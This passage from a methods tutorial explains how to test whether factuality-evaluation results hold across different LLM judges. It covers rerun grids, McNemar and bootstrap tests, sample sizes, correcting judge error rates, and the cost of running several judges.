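These percentages leave out answers that the judge considered refusals or impossible to verify. The Llama judge excluded 77 of Llama 2 13B's 2,000 answers, and the Qwen judge excluded 282. The Qwen judge accepted almost the same number of answers from each model, 275 from Llama 2 13B and 274 from Mistral 7B, so Llama 2 13B's lead came almost entirely from having more answers excluded.

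### When the order survives

Large gaps between systems usually remain when the judge changes, but a system that writes unusual answers can move many places in the ranking, even with a good judge. Rankings are also more stable when the judge determines only part of the score.

*Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI models, used GPT-5.4-mini to grade the answers of 11 models, then regraded them with GPT-5.6-sol. The two judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.91 on calibrated accuracy but only 0.66 on recall for answerable questions. Keyword rules graded the unanswerable questions in both runs. Calibrated accuracy probably includes those questions, and if so, part of that score could not change with the judge.

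Regrading one system's answers cannot show that a ranking of systems is stable. *ListQA* (2026) had four judges grade 9,045 answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that even a judge with 4 billion parameters gave similar scores to the default judge, which has 120 billion. This supports using the small judge for Claude's answers. *ListQA* also concludes that the judges would rank models almost identically, but testing this would require regrading other models' answers too.

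A judge can also lose the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Even with this moderate shift, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others.

The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was much worse. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. Researchers can adjust scores to correct a uniform shift, but not to recover the order of tied proposals. A factuality judge that accepted nearly every claim would cause the same problem, because every system would score close to 100%.

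The failure was specific to the task. When Zhang and Yang had the same two versions score 48 pieces of code review, the newer version was more lenient but still scored good work higher than bad.

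## How to rerun baselines with several judges

To find out whether a new evaluation method is better than older ones or only ran on a better judge, researchers have to run every method on every judge. The comparison of FacTool and Self-Check, with two methods and two judges, is the smallest test of this kind. Larger comparisons take more care, because some methods suit one judge better than another and because differences among a dozen scores can easily arise by chance.

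### Building the grid

1. Save the answers and split them into claims once, so that every method and judge checks the same list.
2. Have people label the claims without seeing any judge's verdicts.
3. Save the search queries and the evidence. For methods that do their own searching, run the whole procedure once with live searches and once with the same saved passages for every judge. The live run tests the complete method, and the saved passages isolate the verdicts. (FIRE's judge decides when to stop searching, so with fixed passages it becomes a different method.)
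4. Choose at least two judges from different developers, including one with downloadable weights.
5. Settle the prompts and output formats on a separate set of claims.
6. Run every method on every judge, and repeat part of the grid with nothing changed.
7. Publish all the scores, the method effect under each judge, and the rank correlation between judges.

Adding a judge from a second developer can expose problems that rerunning one judge cannot. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested 15 expected orderings of chatbots on general benchmarks of answer quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 12 of them in all ten of its runs, but when Claude models also judged, only 8 held in every run of every judge.

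The invented grid below shows the percentage of correct verdicts on 600 labelled claims.

| Method | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Open-weight judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 82.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| Baseline 1 | 79.0 | 83.5 | 77.0 |
| Baseline 2 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| Baseline 3 | 74.5 | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| New method minus Baseline 1 | +3.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Judges 1 and 2 rank the methods in the same order, so Kendall's tau between them is 1. The open-weight judge reverses two of the six pairs, which gives a tau of 0.33 with either of the others. One reversal depends on only six claims and the other on three, so readers need the scores as well as the correlation to judge how serious the disagreement is.

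### Methods tuned to one judge

A rerun can be unfair to a baseline whose developers wrote its prompt for a different model. Sometimes only the output format causes trouble. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of one judge's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because the judge had repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Forcing the reply into a fixed structure almost eliminated these failures. Repairs like this belong in a fair rerun, as long as they keep any reasoning that came before the verdict in the original method.

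Prompt wording is harder to handle, since a prompt that helps one judge can hurt another. The fairest solution is to report two versions of the grid. The first uses the published prompts with only the format repaired. In the second, every method, including the new one, gets the same number of prompt variants and the same development claims for each judge. If the new method leads only in the first version, its advantage probably comes from tuning.

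Some methods won't run with every judge. For example, G-Eval weights its scores by token probabilities, which many newer judges don't provide. In such cases, it is better to leave the table cell empty, or to label a workaround as a modified method, than to fill in a score from another judge.

### Matching the number of calls

Huang and colleagues came close to this design when they tested their answer-reordering method and its baseline on the same 300 questions with each of two judges. But their method makes seven calls per question, while the baseline makes one. For the main results, they averaged the method's scores over three runs, which raised its total to 21 calls per question.

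They controlled for the seven calls by asking the judge seven times about the answers in their original order. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each procedure picked the right answer.

| Procedure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 86.00 | 86.33 |
| Seven calls, same order | 86.00 | 86.67 |
| Seven calls, different orders | 89.33 | 88.00 |
| Three runs of seven orders | 91.33 | 89.67 |

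With seven calls on each side, changing the order gains 3.33 points (ten questions) on GPT-5.4 and 1.33 points (four questions) on Claude. The further gains of 2.00 and 1.67 points in the last row could come from averaging more runs, because there was no control with 21 calls in the same order.

The main gain was statistically significant on GPT-5.4 (*p* = 0.0025) but not on Claude (*p* = 0.064). The two gains differ by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of about −2.6 to +6.6 if the judges' results are independent, so these results are not evidence that the method works on only one judge. Some of the difference may also come from tuning, because Huang and colleagues compared earlier designs on GPT-5.4 before choosing the final one.

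### The judge, its prompt and chance

Some verdicts that change under a new judge would also have changed if the old judge had run again. Yorke (2026) measured this in *Behind Aggregate Scores* on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a judge decides which of two chatbots gave the better answer. All 500 prompts and both chatbots' answers stayed the same.

GPT-4.1 judged them under eight sets of instructions, one for each combination of three choices: whether the criteria were the standard ones or put accuracy first, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict or gave only a label, and whether the prompt described the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran each set at least twice on a fixed snapshot at temperature zero, which is meant to make output as repeatable as possible.

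Rerunning the default instructions changed the outcome (a win for either chatbot, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts, but moved the overall score by only about a point. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one chatbot and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out.

To find the effect of new instructions beyond this noise, Yorke subtracts the average of the two setups' own rerun rates:

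$$\text{excess}=\text{change between setups}-\frac{\text{rerun change}_1+\text{rerun change}_2}{2}.$$

The label-only instructions changed 41.6% of outcomes compared with the default. Rerunning them changed 5.6% of outcomes, so the excess is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 points.

| Change from the default | Outcomes changed | Excess | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 26.9% | 6.7 | −0.49 |
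| Label only | 41.6% | 28.2 | −4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 38.3% | 19.0 | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.0% | about 15 | −3.97 |

One prompt change altered more outcomes than either change of judge. In the Gemini row, the new judge changed more than a third of the outcomes but left the total almost the same.

The two judge rows are weaker evidence than the others. Yorke ran each substitute only once, so the excess for these rows subtracts only GPT-4.1's rerun rate. The substitutes ran in May 2026 with different software and generation settings, and the comparison rerun of GPT-4.1 took place in August under a model name that did not specify the snapshot. The rows therefore compare whole setups rather than models alone.

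The study also had no correct answers to compare with, except for a few prompts that could be checked. On one programming problem, the default setup gave a decisive win to a program that failed all three examples in the prompt. The program that passed all three won under the accuracy-first instructions and with both substitute judges.

Judges differ too much in how often they change their verdicts on a rerun for one study to reuse another's rate. The four judges in Ayyagari's study changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts on pairs of answers. These rates may be too low, because a provider can return a stored reply to a repeated request. Turning off this caching, where the provider allows it, gives a more accurate rate.

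### Testing a three-point gap

Yorke points out that a three-point gap between systems lies within the range that a change of judge can produce. A gap of that size can also be hard to distinguish from chance when the judge stays the same. Suppose the verdicts of the new method and Baseline 1 on Judge 1 in the invented grid break down like this:

| | Baseline 1 right | Baseline 1 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
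| New method right | 438 | 54 | 492 |
| New method wrong | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| Total | 474 | 126 | 600 |

McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for two classifiers on the same items, uses only the 90 claims that exactly one method got right. If the methods were equally good, each of these claims would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

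$$\chi^2=\frac{(54-36)^2}{54+36}=3.6,$$

which gives *p* = 0.058. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, uses a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, and here *p* would rise to 0.073. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the "mid-p" version for small tests, which gives about 0.06. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the three-point lead is not significant in any version.

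A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the gap. A program draws 600 claims at random from the original 600, allowing repeats, and keeps both methods' verdicts on each claim together. It calculates the gap, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which in this example would run from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. Unlike McNemar's test, the bootstrap also works for false-claim F1. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, because they tend to be too narrow.

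To test whether the difference between two methods depends on the judge, the program has to keep four verdicts together for each claim, one for each combination of method and judge. The new method leads Baseline 1 by 3.0 points on Judge 1 and trails it by 1.0 on the open-weight judge, so the interaction, which is the difference between those two gaps, is 4.0 points. If the methods disagree equally often on both judges and the judges' results are independent, the interval for the interaction is about −0.4 to 8.4 points, which includes zero, so the apparent reversal could be chance.

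A full grid of four methods and three judges also involves 18 comparisons, six pairs of methods for each judge. If none of the methods really differed, we would still expect about one *p*-value below 0.05. Holm's procedure corrects for this by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With 90 disagreements, a four-point gap has a *p*-value of 0.011, which would pass on its own but fail as the smallest of 18. The five-point gap between the new method and Baseline 2 would pass, at 0.0016. Researchers who only care about the new method can say so in advance and test only its nine comparisons. Arawjo prefers two related procedures, Shaffer's and Romano–Wolf, which detect more real differences when the comparisons overlap.

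### How many claims are enough

The number of claims needed depends on the gap δ and on *d*, the share of claims that exactly one method gets right. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 0.05 level,

$$N\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

With *d* = 0.15, as in the example, detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,300 claims. It takes about 860 if the methods disagree in this way on 10% of claims, and about 2,600 if they do so on 30%. Dividing the threshold by 18 to correct for 18 comparisons would raise the 1,300 to about 2,400.

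Standard sample-size calculators can lead to test sets that are too small. In an example from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), a paired comparison of accuracies of 65% and 60% needs 1,028 items. Taking the sample size for unpaired groups from any of three common sources, including the program G*Power, and then applying the usual adjustment for pairing gives 515.

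We can also solve the formula for the smallest gap a test set can reliably detect. For 600 claims and *d* = 0.15, it is 4.4 points. For the 233 FacTool claims, it would be about 7 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports a comparison on 200 questions with 35 disagreements, where the smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points. A finding of "no significant difference" on a set that small is very weak evidence that the methods perform equally.

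These numbers assume independent claims, but claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The usual correction, which Kotawala applies to model comparisons, is the design effect 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *r* is the within-answer correlation of the difference between the two methods. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so 600 claims are worth about 430 independent ones. With 35 claims per answer, as in ChatGPT's biographies, they are worth only about 136. It is therefore better to use a few claims from each of many answers than every claim from a few long ones, and the bootstrap should resample whole answers.

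### Error rates from a labelled sample

Comparing evaluation methods requires human labels for every claim. Someone who only wants to score chatbots can label a sample of claims and use it to correct the judge's scores, although sampling adds uncertainty.

Suppose a judge accepts 69% of 600 claims from one chatbot. People then label 200 other claims from the same chatbot and find 120 supported and 80 unsupported. The judge accepts 114 of the supported claims and 24 of the unsupported ones, so *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.30. The correction from the FActScore section gives a factual precision of 60%.

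*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the variance of that estimate. If *p* is the share of *n* claims that the judge accepts, and people labelled *m*₁ supported and *m*₀ unsupported claims, the variance is

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_1}}{(t-f)^2}.$$

The first term comes from the 600 judged claims. The other two come from not knowing the error rates exactly. (The published interval also makes small adjustments for small samples, which the table leaves out.)

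| Estimate | Factual precision | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 69% | ±3.7 |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 60% | ±5.7 |
| Corrected, error rates from 200 labels | 60% | ±9.1 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±5.5 |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the corrected value. The corrected estimate is less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone, so this judge didn't help. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found the same problem with real judges. It tested seven on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes comparing chatbots, and none was accurate enough for its corrected score to be more precise than human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

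Prediction-powered inference, in the last row, uses the same data but starts from the human result and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on the 600 claims and its rate on the labelled sample. A weak judge gets little weight, so in large samples the result should be at least as precise as the human labels alone. But the labelled claims must be a random sample of the claims from the system under test. If the labelled sample has a different share of true claims, the result is biased. The correction with *t* and *f* still works in that case, as long as those rates stay the same.

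Judge scores need a correction even when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false findings. For ratings on a five-point scale, the problem was often worst when judge-human agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

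As with Inst-LLaMA, comparing systems requires separate error rates for each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example from biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate rates gave a difference of −0.2 points, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because *t* − *f* for Gemma's answers was only about 0.09. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. With a judge that poor, it is best to use another judge or rely on people.

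### When a judge changes or disappears

A labelled set is also the best protection against the withdrawal of a judge model. The new judge can check the same claims as the old one, which gives error rates for both without new human work. This comparison has to happen while the old judge is still available, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 means before mid-January 2027. Ayyagari wanted to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study.

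The shared set should include answers from every system in the ranking, because a new judge often shifts some systems' scores more than others.

Even a dated snapshot can behave differently if the provider changes the software or hardware that runs it. Regularly rerunning the judge on saved claims can catch such changes. If a rerun of 200 claims normally changes about ten verdicts and this month's rerun changes 24, something has probably changed, and the new scores should not go into the same table as the old ones until someone has checked.

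For each run, researchers should record the model snapshot, provider, date, temperature, reasoning budget and full prompt. They should also save the judge's complete replies, the evidence it read and the answers it graded. Others can then use the replies to recover verdicts that the original software misread, or to count undecided verdicts differently.

An open-weight judge gives the grid one column that people can rerun years later if they save the weights and record the software version, though its verdicts may still vary a little. Its error rates cannot be used to estimate those of a retired commercial judge, so the shared labelled set is still needed.

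### What a grid costs, and what to drop first

Four methods, three judges and 600 claims make 7,200 checks. Ayyagari's pilot tests cost about $33 for some 3,700 judge calls, or 0.9 cents each. At that rate, one call per check would cost about $64. Methods that write queries and search need more calls. The eight combinations in the FIRE comparison cost about 1.6 cents per check, including most of the searches, so all 7,200 would cost roughly $120. A judge as expensive as o1-preview was in FIRE would alone add about $550.

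Labelling may cost as much as judging. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, so having one annotator label 600 claims from 17 long biographies would cost about $70. Labelling a few claims from each of 200 biographies would give a much better test but cost more, because the annotator would have to look up 200 people.

A small team should first drop full repeats of the grid. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for published leaderboards, which would raise the bill to $320 to $590. But random changes between runs already show up as extra disagreements in a paired test, so a single run gives a fair interval. In Ayyagari's analysis, uncertainty from the choice of prompts left many neighbouring chatbots impossible to separate. Adding the judge's run-to-run noise made no difference in six of seven combinations of judge and benchmark, and made one more pair impossible to separate in the seventh.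 Repeating 100 claims for each method and judge would cost $10 to $20 and is enough to spot an unusually unstable judge.

The most expensive judge should be cut next, as long as two judges from different developers remain, and then the weakest baseline. The number of claims should be reduced last. Halving it to 300 would halve the judging cost but raise the smallest gap the test could reliably detect from 4.4 points to 6.2.
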